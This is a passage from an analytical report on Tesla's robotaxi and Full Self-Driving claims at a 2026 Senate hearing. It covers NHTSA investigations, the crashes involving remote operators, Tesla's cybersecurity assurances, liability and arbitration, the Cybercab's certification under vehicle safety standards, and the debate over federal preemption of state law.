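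Lambert writes that Tesla always ends up blaming the driver. Tesla was apparently right about the driver's role in Texas, and the phone in Nissen's case partly supports the company. Tesla could defend itself better by releasing the descriptions, unless they contradict its account.

Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of all crashes that companies have reported involving Level 2 systems, nearly 4,000 in total. This share doesn't measure relative danger. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla owners probably drive more miles with such systems than other carmakers' customers do. Tesla's cars also report crashes automatically, while NHTSA found that most other carmakers rely mainly on customers to tell them.

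### Red lights and oncoming lanes

The Autopilot investigation was mostly about drivers who failed to respond to hazards they could have seen. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD making dangerous moves with little warning. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

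In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Other reports describe cars turning into oncoming lanes, crossing double yellow lines or going straight from turn-only lanes.

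NHTSA is asking whether such maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision". Drivers can have very little time to intervene. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light 5 meters from the cross traffic and begins to accelerate at 2 meters per second squared. A driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds stops it within about 3 meters. If the driver brakes a second later, the car is already in the cross traffic. Even a driver who is watching the road may react late, because a car that has stopped correctly at a red light gives the driver no particular reason to expect it to move before the light changes.

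By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla how long before each violation the car had warned the driver, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. The answers could matter a great deal for the dispute over responsibility, because Tesla can't reasonably blame a driver for a crash that even an attentive one had no time to prevent.

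*Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* (Jain, 2026) reports that in January NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February to finish reviewing 8,313 records. Tesla told the agency that its keyword searches were returning many items unrelated to traffic violations, so the number is not a count of violations. In March, Electrek described the traffic-violation case as still open, alongside the reduced-visibility investigation and a separate inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes. As of early December, NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed the traffic-violation case or upgraded it to an engineering analysis.

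## Safety monitors, remote operators and hackers

When FSD (Supervised) makes a mistake, the car's owner is supposed to correct it. In a Robotaxi, Tesla employees have done some of that work, either from the passenger seat or from an office. Moravy claims the taxis run at Level 4, where no human has to drive or keep watch, so it matters how much of this work the employees do. A connection that lets an employee drive a car from an office could also be useful to a hacker.

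### Monitors, advisers and remote operators

A safety monitor rides in the car and can intervene. A remote adviser responds to the car's requests for help, for example by approving a way around a blocked lane, but the software keeps driving and can reject the advice. A remote operator drives the car over a network connection.

Most companies say they use only advisers. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks are built to refuse remote driving commands, and that a truck is supposed to make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway, if it gets no answer to a question. Waymo has remote staff in the United States and the Philippines, but Peña told Markey at the hearing that "They do not drive the vehicles" (SlashGear, *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*).

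Tesla has used monitors, advisers and remote operators. Monitors rode in every Austin taxi for the first seven months, and Reuters still saw some there in May 2026. In July, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), Tesla had not yet used faster routes without someone in the car. Remote staff have supported the service since it opened. Employees followed the first unmonitored taxis in another car, but it isn't clear whether they could do anything besides watch.

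A company can test a Level 4 system with a monitor aboard, because the SAE level describes what the system is designed to do. But as with FSD (Supervised), a good record with a human aboard can't show that the car is ready to drive alone. In July 2025 a Robotaxi drove toward an oncoming train, and Fortune (2025) treated the near miss as evidence that the cars still needed humans to prevent collisions.

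Remote advice is compatible with Level 4 because the software still does the driving, but it can go wrong. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote adviser. The software could have rejected the advice.

Remote driving is harder to reconcile with Level 4. The car is not operating at Level 4 while a person is driving it, though it could still be doing so for the rest of the trip. An operator who moves a car after it has stopped safely by itself is doing much the same job as an employee who walks over and gets in. But if the operator has to watch the car continuously and take over to prevent a crash, the car depends on human supervision, as a Level 2 car does.

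The evidence is mixed on whether Tesla's remote staff can take over its taxis on their own initiative. Reuters described remote monitors who watched the first Austin taxis and were "available to grab control", and former employees said they could see on video when those monitors took over. Tesla later told Markey that its remote staff wait for requests for help and cannot connect to cars at will. Both accounts could be right if Tesla changed its practice after the launch, but the company hasn't said it did.

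### What Tesla told Senator Markey

Senator Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff on 3 February 2026, the day before the hearing. Karen Steakley, a public policy director at Tesla, replied on 26 March that the company had run a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. That period includes the seven months when every car had a safety monitor.

Tesla calls all its remote staff remote assistance operators, whether they are advising a car or driving it. All are employees based in Austin, Texas, or Palo Alto, California. They can talk to passengers, lock or unlock doors, restart a car's systems, change its destination or path, or move it a short distance forward or backward.

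Direct driving is the last resort, and Steakley wrote that Tesla uses it only in "rare cases". An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Elsewhere in the letter, she says the car must be stationary before an operator takes control. Operators do this to move a car that "may be in a compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

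That purpose raises a question about Level 4, because a Level 4 car is supposed to bring itself to a safe state. Stopping in a quiet dead end meets that requirement, but stopping on a railroad crossing does not, even if an operator moves the car a minute later. Nobody outside Tesla can tell which situation is more typical without a count of where the cars were when operators took over.

The speed cap is a sensible precaution, because a car at 10 miles per hour has one-ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30. But a remote operator sees the road after a delay, and the operator's commands take time to reach the car. Tesla gave no figures for its delay, but other companies reported one-way averages of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. If a child stepped out in front of a car moving at 10 miles per hour (about 4.5 meters per second), a delay of 0.2 seconds each way would mean the car traveled 1.8 meters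 before a command to brake could arrive, even if the operator reacted instantly.

Steakley gave more detail about staff qualifications. Operators must have held a US driver's license for at least three years, keep a clean driving record, and pass a drug test before they start. They work at most five days in a row, and a shift typically includes seven and a half hours of active work. Tesla logs every remote action and audits a selection of sessions each week.

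She left four of Markey's 14 questions unanswered, citing trade secrets:

- how often remote staff step in
- how long the delays are
- which crashes or near misses they contributed to
- what internal rules govern them, including how many cars each person covers

She also gave no staff numbers, although Markey had asked how many people worked at each location. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo told him it had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, which is one for every 43 cars. A comparable figure for Tesla would give some idea of how much help its cars need, though a small service can have more staff than it needs.

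None of the seven companies disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. Markey's office considered this especially concerning in Tesla's case because Tesla lets those staff drive its cars remotely. That is a fair reason to single the company out, and the intervention rate would be stronger evidence for or against the Level 4 claim than anything else in the letter. On 31 March Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's remote operations.

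Remote driving probably became more important to Tesla when the Cybercab entered service in September. Smith had told the committee that first responders sometimes have to move stuck automated vehicles themselves. A police officer can do this with a Model Y, but the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so an officer who finds one blocking a road may have to wait for Tesla to move it.

### Crashes under remote control

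Remote operators had already crashed two Robotaxis in Austin when Moravy testified. Markey had asked for this information, but Steakley didn't mention either crash in her letter. The public learned of them only when Tesla released its crash descriptions in May 2026.

In July 2025, a car stopped at the side of a street and wouldn't move forward, so its safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, sped up, turned left, and drove over the curb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. The crash caused a minor injury, according to Electrek.

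In January 2026 a monitor in another car asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took control while the car was stopped, then drove straight into a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 miles per hour. Nobody was reported hurt. A summary of NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* still lists the automated driving system as "Verified Engaged", so a reader who hadn't seen the description of the crash would blame the software for the operator's mistake.

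The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, about a month after Tesla opened its service there. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While a remote operator was assisting it, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour. Electrek notes that this was the first report in which Tesla formally listed the driver as remote.

Crash reports don't show how many remote interventions ended safely, so Electrek's observation that "every remote intervention that has appeared in a crash report ended in a collision" would be true however safe the interventions were. Comparing crashes with distance driven is more useful. Remote operators were driving in five of the 43 crashes in Motorhead's count, about 12 percent, but they must have driven a far smaller share of the miles if Tesla uses them as rarely as Steakley wrote. If they drove one mile in 1,000,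 for example, they would have crashed about 130 times as often per mile as the cars did otherwise.

That number is invented, and the comparison is unfair to the operators, who take over only where the software is already stuck. They also drove slowly, and the three publicly described crashes did little harm. Still, Tesla calls remote driving "a redundancy measure", and a backup that often crashes is weak. The crashes also complicate Moravy's argument from human error, because the errors in these cases came from people Tesla had brought in to help the computer.

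### Senator Kim's questions about hacking

Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who worked on national security before entering Congress, asked Peña and Moravy how they protected their cars from cyberattacks. He also asked whether any attack had reached a vehicle's data, features or controls.

According to *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*, Moravy said that the controls for accelerating, braking and steering sit in a core layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". He also said that two people must sign any new software with separate keys before a car will accept it. On whether anyone had ever taken control of a Tesla, he said "the answer is quite simply no".

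The assurance about the core layer is hard to reconcile with remote driving. Someone in an office in Austin who steers a car into a fence has accessed its controls from outside, in the ordinary sense of the words. Owners can do something similar over a short distance with Actually Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that moves a car to its owner. NHTSA opened an investigation into the feature and described its concern as "remote vehicle control through handheld phone apps".

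Tesla doesn't appear to have addressed the conflict directly, but Steakley's letter suggests an explanation. She wrote that the automated driving system must grant a remote operator access, and that the car checks the connection and its own condition before accepting any command. It also limits speed and acceleration. The operator's commands may therefore go to the driving software, which passes them to the steering and brakes only if they fall within those limits. If so, nobody outside the car reaches the core layer directly, and Moravy's answer could accurately describe the design.

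Moravy's answer was still misleading. Senator Kim wanted to know whether someone else could control the car, and the route a command takes through the computer makes little difference to a passenger. Moravy could have said that Tesla's staff can drive the cars remotely at low speed, then explained how the company keeps other people out. Steakley's letter describes reasonable protections, including encrypted connections and a physical security device that operators must use to log in. If a hacker did get in, the 10-mile-per-hour limit would reduce the danger, unless the hacker also disabled it.

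The two-person rule guards against a different danger, someone sending harmful software to the whole fleet. A digital signature is a code calculated from the software and a secret key. The car checks the code before installing anything, and the check fails if anyone has altered the software. With two keys required, one dishonest employee or one stolen key isn't enough to get harmful software installed. This is a good safeguard, because a single update can reach millions of cars. It doesn't help if a hacker later finds a flaw in software that both people signed.

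### Research demonstrations and criminal attacks

Moravy's claim that nobody has ever taken control of a Tesla is wrong if it includes researchers. In September 2016 Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, showed that it could apply the brakes of a moving Model S from 12 miles away. Tesla fixed the flaws within about ten days, said the risk to customers had been very low, and strengthened its checks on software signatures. In 2019 the group published research in which it steered a Tesla with a game controller. Tesla replied that it had fixed the main weakness in earlier updates.

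The researchers demonstrated these attacks on their own cars and told Tesla about the flaws so it could fix them. No publicly known case appears to involve a criminal taking over the steering or brakes of a customer's moving Tesla. Moravy may have meant only attacks of that kind, in which case his "no" fits the public evidence, but he didn't limit his answer to them.

He also answered only part of Kim's question, which covered data and features as well as control. In 2022 David Colombo, a German teenager, reported gaining access to more than 25 Teslas through a flaw in third-party software that some owners used. He could unlock doors but not steer or brake. Thieves have also defeated keyless entry systems to steal Teslas and many other makes of car. These are security failures, though much less dangerous than a stranger driving an occupied car.

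Moravy correctly told Kim that Tesla pays people to try to break into its cars. Since 2019 Tesla has taken part in Pwn2Own, a contest that rewards researchers for finding security flaws. In 2024 the French security company Synacktiv won $200,000 and a Model 3 there for compromising one of Tesla's vehicle computers. Moravy's claim that Tesla is the only carmaker to pay for such work is too broad, because Fiat Chrysler began paying researchers for reports of security flaws in 2016.

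Although Tesla has repaired the flaws and redesigned much of its hardware, so the old demonstrations aren't evidence that today's cars are vulnerable, they show that a company can be mistaken in believing its controls are out of hackers' reach. A successful attack would also be more dangerous in a driverless taxi, where there may be nobody in the driver's seat to brake or take the wheel.

### The Houston manager's lawsuit

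In July 2026 news outlets reported on a federal lawsuit by Javier Medrano, who had managed Tesla's test fleet in Houston. He ran the fleet before Tesla opened its taxi service in the city, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*. His unproven allegations concern the safety operators who rode in test cars, not remote staff.

Medrano alleges that Tesla set a baseline of one manager for every 15 operators but left him in charge of 38. Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* reports that his suit covers work between October 2024 and 1 May 2025. He says he warned a director that he might stop sleeping and eating properly, and that the director replied, "I don't get the impression you're drowning."

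The suit alleges that after one crash, Medrano took the operator's call while "physically asleep" and gave her unsafe guidance. She stayed at the scene for an hour, where an allegedly impaired person approached her. Medrano says human resources staff had told him to put his phone on Do Not Disturb, according to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*. He also says Tesla fired him for raising safety concerns, and he wants his job back, along with lost pay and damages. Tesla had not responded to Engadget's request for comment by publication.

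The ratio of 38 operators to one manager covers three shifts. If Tesla divided the operators evenly, about 13 were on duty at a time, which is within the alleged baseline for a single shift. Medrano complains that he was the only manager for all three. If he is right, the main danger was a tired supervisor. Steakley's letter describes rest rules meant to prevent such fatigue in remote operators, but she doesn't say whether similar rules apply to their managers.

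## Liability and the national law Tesla asked for

Someone hurt by a driverless car has no human driver to sue, so the claim falls on a company. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Moravy who would accept liability if a Robotaxi crashed because of a software, or possibly hardware, error. Moravy said that in the "unlikely event" of a software error in Tesla's autonomous driving system, "we would take liability for that event", according to *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*. He compared this to a driver's liability for a mistake under current law.

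### What the pledge covers

Moravy's pledge applies most clearly when nobody disputes the cause of a crash, such as when Tesla's logs show that a Robotaxi detected a red light and drove through it anyway. Tesla would probably have to pay even without the pledge, because American law already holds manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products. Smith would go further and treat the company as the car's driver.

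Moravy's comparison with a driver could help victims more than the promise itself. To win against a human who ran a red light, a victim has to show what the driver did but does not have to explain why. A product-liability suit usually requires proof of a defect, which may mean paying experts to examine a neural network that even its engineers find hard to interpret. If Tesla accepted the standard that applies to drivers, victims would not have to prove a defect. But Moravy limited the promise to a "software error", and Tesla could still ask the victim to prove one.

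The causes of many crashes are disputed. If a Robotaxi brakes suddenly and another car hits it from behind, Tesla may say the software was avoiding a pedestrian, while the other driver saw nobody. Tesla holds the video and the logs, and Moravy didn't say who would decide whether the software had made an error. His wording also leaves out mistakes by remote operators, such as the one who drove a Robotaxi into a fence in July 2025. Employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work, so the victim of such a crash would have a claim under that rule rather than under the pledge.

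Moreno had also asked about hardware, but Moravy didn't answer that part. The omission may not matter much, since the law on defective products covers a failed brake or a broken camera, and Tesla builds and runs its own taxis. Cases that fall between hardware and software are harder. If low sun blinds a working camera and the software doesn't detect the problem, Tesla could argue that nothing malfunctioned. NHTSA is investigating crashes of roughly this kind in customers' cars.

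Neither the question nor the answer covered FSD (Supervised). Tesla considers the owner to be the driver and responsible for any crash, but courts don't have to accept that.

### The Florida verdict

In April 2019 a Model S on Autopilot went through a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and hit two people standing beside a parked car. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the blame on him and one-third on Tesla.

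Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

The case also shows why access to data matters when the cause of a crash is disputed. Smith told senators in written answers that Tesla had insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash. An independent expert then recovered the data from a car part, and Tesla acknowledged that it also had a copy on its servers.

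In February 2026, about two weeks after the hearing, the trial judge upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, and the ruling allowed the company to take the case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

The verdict shows that Tesla can be found liable even when the driver admits to being inattentive, though not that it is liable whenever a supervised system is on. The case concerned Autopilot, not FSD, and two California juries had found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

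### Arbitration

Smith wrote that the Florida victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whose contracts require arbitration. In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge and jury. The proceedings are often secret, and the loser has little chance of an appeal.

The same distinction could apply to the victims of a single Robotaxi crash. A pedestrian has signed nothing and can go to court, while a passenger has accepted Tesla's terms to ride. Under an arbitration clause, Tesla could "take liability" for the passenger's injuries, as Moravy promised, without a jury hearing the evidence.

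Senators from both parties objected to such arbitration clauses, but they directed their questions at Waymo. Cantwell said she would not let a common practice from software downloads spread to cars. Moreno said that a driver has no arbitration agreement with someone he hits, and asked Peña to agree that Waymo should not rely on one. Peña said this was outside his expertise and offered to get back to him. Moreno didn't ask Moravy the same question in that exchange.

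Smith told Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois that forced arbitration burdens disabled passengers most. Unlike many passengers, a blind person who dislikes a company's terms can't drive instead. Arbitration clauses often rule out class actions as well, so a company that repeatedly refuses wheelchair users might face a series of small private disputes instead of one large public case.

States can do little about this because the Supreme Court has held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state bans on class-action waivers. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 2022 for sexual assault and harassment. A national law on automated vehicles could include a similar exception for people the vehicles injure, though Moravy did not ask for one.

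### What Tesla asked Congress for

Moravy urged Congress to create a federal framework for automated vehicles, modernize decades-old safety standards, and make NHTSA a "gold standard" for the world. He did not propose legislative wording or mention preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, although it was one of the most disputed issues at the hearing.

Cruz asked Moravy why Tesla needed national rules soon. Moravy said a patchwork of state regulations created "a lot of uncertainty" for a manufacturer, and that federal vehicle standards should be made consistent for cars built to be driverless.

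State laws and federal vehicle standards pose separate problems for Tesla. State laws govern how a company may operate driverless cars. The federal standards for building a car are already the same in all 50 states, but they assume a human driver. Overriding every state law would leave in place the federal rule that requires a brake pedal, which the Cybercab lacks.

NHTSA can also change its own standards without a new law. Tesla needs Congress mainly to limit what states may require, to raise the cap on exemptions, or to give the agency more money and new duties.

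Moravy's economic case rested on jobs and competition with China. He cited research by advocacy groups predicting more than three million new jobs by 2035, and told Cruz that Tesla had invested over $2 billion in a production line in Texas. The line would start with 1,200 jobs a shift and grow to 5,000 jobs, with perhaps ten times as many at suppliers. These figures leave out people who drive for a living. Moreno raised the issue of drivers with Waymo. He said its fares were almost identical to Uber's, and in his view the company was taking the cost of labor out of the business.

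Moravy warned that China would become the century's dominant manufacturer of transportation if the United States fell behind. Peters and Cruz made similar arguments. A national market could plausibly help American companies grow, but Smith pointed out that China doesn't have uniform rules either. A company there must negotiate with each city where it wants to run cars without a safety driver.

### The comparison with aviation

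Moravy's model for a national regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He wrote that its creation in 1958 gave innovators the framework they needed to lead the world in aircraft and commercial flight.

Moravy's aviation analogy simplifies the history. The federal government had already been certifying aircraft since the 1920s when Congress created the FAA after a series of midair collisions. The analogy's best point is that regulation probably did help the industry by making people willing to fly. A trusted regulator could do the same for driverless cars.

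But the FAA approves aircraft before they carry passengers. A manufacturer must show that a new design meets the agency's requirements, then show that its factory can build the design consistently. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate, and the pilots need licenses. By contrast, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them afterwards.

If Congress copied the aviation system, Tesla would have to convince the government that its driving software was safe before carrying customers. Moravy did not ask for this. Europe's system is closer to aviation's because authorities there approve a type of car before it goes on sale, which is why Tesla has had to work with the Dutch vehicle authority.

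Approval in advance does not guarantee safety either. Cantwell drew on her experience with Boeing. The FAA had certified the company's 737 Max, leaving much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees, and two of the planes then crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Cantwell doubted that Boeing had understood software well enough, and feared that NHTSA might have the same weakness.

Smith told Peters that people who work on car safety tend to ask whether they can save one more life, whereas aviation treats any crash as an unacceptable failure. He thinks automated driving has to move to aviation's attitude. Moravy's seven-fold claim reflects the car-safety attitude, since it compares Tesla with an average that includes tens of thousands of deaths a year.

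### Standards that assume a driver

The federal standards "were written for vehicles with human drivers", as NHTSA quoted its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, as saying. In a research project lasting several years, NHTSA examined 81 of them to see how they could apply to automated vehicles. Many pose no difficulty, since a seat belt works in the same way whoever is driving. The main problems for a car like the Cybercab are in these standards:

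| Standard | How it assumes a driver | NHTSA's work on a change |
|---|---|---|
| 102, transmission | The car displays the selected gear | Proposal in March 2026 |
| 103 and 104, windshield | Defrosters and wipers keep the driver's view clear | Proposals by June 2026 |
| 108, lighting | Turning the steering wheel back cancels the turn signal | On the rulemaking agenda |
| 110, tires | A label with tire information goes on the driver's side | Proposal in April 2026 |
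| 111, rear visibility | The driver uses mirrors | On the rulemaking agenda |
| 126, stability control | Tests involve turning the steering wheel | On the rulemaking agenda |
| 135, brakes | A foot control operates the brakes | Proposal in June 2026 |

Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, acknowledged in an interview with Bloomberg that no standard directly requires a steering wheel, but said that the rules contain "some indirect references" to one (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026).

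The brake standard is the most awkward for Tesla because its wording is plain. The June proposal, described in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, would drop the requirement for hand or foot controls in cars that no human will ever drive. Those cars would still have to stop within the same distances, and cars that kept manual controls would have to meet the old rules.

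That seems a sensible way to modernize a standard, since a short stopping distance makes people safer, unlike a pedal that nobody can use. The tests would still show only that the car stops when the software applies the brakes, not that the software would brake for a child.

### The Cybercab's certification

Without waiting for the new rules, Tesla certified that the Cybercab met every applicable standard and began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Tesla had reached that conclusion, and in particular whether it had decided that some standards did not apply.

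Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead, but the law limits a manufacturer to 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) notes that Musk's strategy depends on building Cybercabs by the millions. It also describes the precedent of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which self-certified a car without human controls in 2022. NHTSA questioned the certification, and after a standoff of about two years Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. It received one in the summer of 2026, under a process the agency had streamlined the year before.

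Tesla may have expected a friendlier reception because NHTSA was already rewriting the standards. Moravy told investors that Tesla had "a great relationship" with Morrison and had been open with the agency about the Cybercab for years. NHTSA responded to the launch by saying that "existing standards remain in force" until it had finished its work.

On 10 September the agency followed up with a Special Order, a legal demand for answers under oath. It contained 21 requests and carried penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). Simshauser, who had said the standards needed updating for driverless cars, signed the order.

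Tesla's likely defense is that a rule about what a driver sees or touches doesn't apply when software does all the driving. This is persuasive for some standards, since NHTSA told Google in 2016 that software could count as the driver under some rules. But the agency also said then that it couldn't waive the requirement for a foot-operated brake, and its 2026 proposal to remove that requirement suggests it still thinks the rule needs changing.

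Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. This may explain why the agency described the cars as lacking "permanently attached" controls. If Tesla fitted a wheel and pedals for the tests and then removed them, it could face a different problem, because manufacturers may not disable equipment that a standard requires.

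Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla met that deadline, but the public version of its answer is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Some of the engineering data may well deserve protection, but it is harder to see why Tesla's interpretation of a public regulation should be confidential.

If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab breaks the rules, it can seek a recall and fines. Tesla fixes many recalled cars with a software update, but an update can't add a pedal. New standards might not make the cars already on the road compliant, because a vehicle has to meet the standards in force when it was built. Tesla could still ask the agency to excuse a violation as inconsequential to safety, which might be reasonable for missing mirrors.

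### Preemption and state law

Cruz argued at the hearing that congressional inaction was itself "unsafe", because differing state laws could delay technology that saves lives. He wanted uniform safety standards, clearer liability rules and a national market. Peters agreed that Congress had waited too long and called for a bipartisan section in the highway bill, but he emphasized public trust and keeping automotive jobs in Michigan more than Cruz did.

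Farrah's position was milder than Cruz's rhetoric. He said a federal framework should complement the 26 state laws that already allow driverless cars, "not replace them". Cantwell took this to mean that Farrah opposed preempting the states.

Smith was the most skeptical of preemption. He called it "at best premature and at worst dangerously counterproductive", because the federal government had so few rules to replace the state rules it would remove. States can order unsafe vehicles off the road, he argued, and local control lets people who are nervous about the technology restrict it without fighting it everywhere. He thinks Congress should give federal regulators instructions and resources, and that many states would then gladly defer to them.

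He also doubts that preemption would bring the certainty companies want, given how the Supreme Court has applied the 1966 vehicle-safety law. The law provides that meeting federal standards doesn't protect a manufacturer from being sued. In 2000 the court nevertheless blocked a suit over a missing airbag, because the federal standard had let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. In 2011 it allowed a suit over a lap-only seat belt, although the standard had given carmakers a choice there too.

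Preemption could therefore affect the value of Moravy's liability pledge. If a future law set federal standards for driving software, Tesla might argue that meeting them shielded it from some claims. The victim would then need a court to decide whether Congress had meant to bar those claims.

Smith raised 12 questions about the preemption section of the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill that was pending when he wrote in late February. He asked whether a state could still require an automated-driving company to hold the equivalent of a driver's license, and whether it could require robotaxis to accommodate wheelchairs. He found that one passage barred states from prohibiting the sale of automated vehicles, while another appeared to preserve state laws on their sale.

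The bill could also stop NHTSA and the states from requiring basic manual controls for emergencies. Smith wants first responders to have these controls, with safeguards, because a car might block a fire engine while its remote staff are too busy to help.

Cruz has a fair point that 50 sets of rules would burden a company trying to expand, but there is little evidence that state laws have held Tesla back. Tesla is absent from Arizona, where the rules are permissive, and has not applied for California's driverless testing permit.

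### The safety case

Farrah wanted Congress to make every company produce a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough for the road. Peña also supported the idea, and the SELF DRIVE Act would require one. For a Robotaxi, the document might have to explain how the software handles school buses, what happens when glare blinds the cameras, and how many miles of testing support each claim.

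This would cover the driving software, which existing standards leave out, and would have forced Tesla to justify moving from supervised to driverless operation.

How much a safety case achieved would depend on who checked it. Cantwell had heard companies describe the safety case as a living document, but her experience with aviation made her wary. "So we cannot just rely on a checklist," she said. She also raised NHTSA's staff losses, and Smith told her that the automated driving office could fit in a McDonald's. A depleted agency would struggle to examine thousands of pages of engineering argument.

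Smith supports safety cases that companies keep up to date and outsiders scrutinize. He worried that the House bill might require one only when a vehicle was new. Publication is another weak point, because Tesla's one-sentence public answer about the Cybercab suggests that companies would publish little of their safety cases if the law let them decide.

### Congress and NHTSA after the hearing

In May 2026, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Transportation Committee introduced the BUILD America 250 Act, the highway bill that Cruz and Peters had hoped to use. It would authorize $580 billion over five years for roads, bridges, transit and rail, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo (2026)). The Energy and Commerce Committee handles vehicle safety in the House, so the two committees would have to cooperate to include a section on automated cars in a highway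 bill.

The Senate Commerce Committee also approved a narrower bill on 22 July, a measure from Moreno to ban certain Chinese cars, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026). At the hearing, Moreno attacked Waymo for using vehicles from a subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Peña answered that those vehicles arrived with no connectivity and that Waymo installed its own system in the United States.

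Later that month Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters want national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency crews. Meanwhile, Markey and Blumenthal were pressing for wider crash reporting.

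NHTSA moved faster on the part of Tesla's request that didn't need Congress. By September it had begun eight rulemakings to adapt its standards, covering ten standards by the law firm Sidley's count. The agency said in June that once the rulemakings were complete, companies might no longer need exemptions for individual vehicles. That would remove the 2,500-vehicle cap as an obstacle for Tesla without a vote in Congress.

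Those changes remove requirements, but the agency has also started on a rule that would add some. It would define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. Morrison told Bloomberg in July that he aimed to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The need was already evident, because Waymo had recently recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed.

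Morrison wants objective tests, so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. Tests suit self-certification better than safety cases do, because a regulator can repeat a test but has to judge the argument in a safety case. However, companies can train software to pass known tests, and the situations that cause crashes are often ones nobody thought to test. Requiring both tests and safety cases could cover more of the risk, provided NHTSA had enough people to run the tests and read the arguments.
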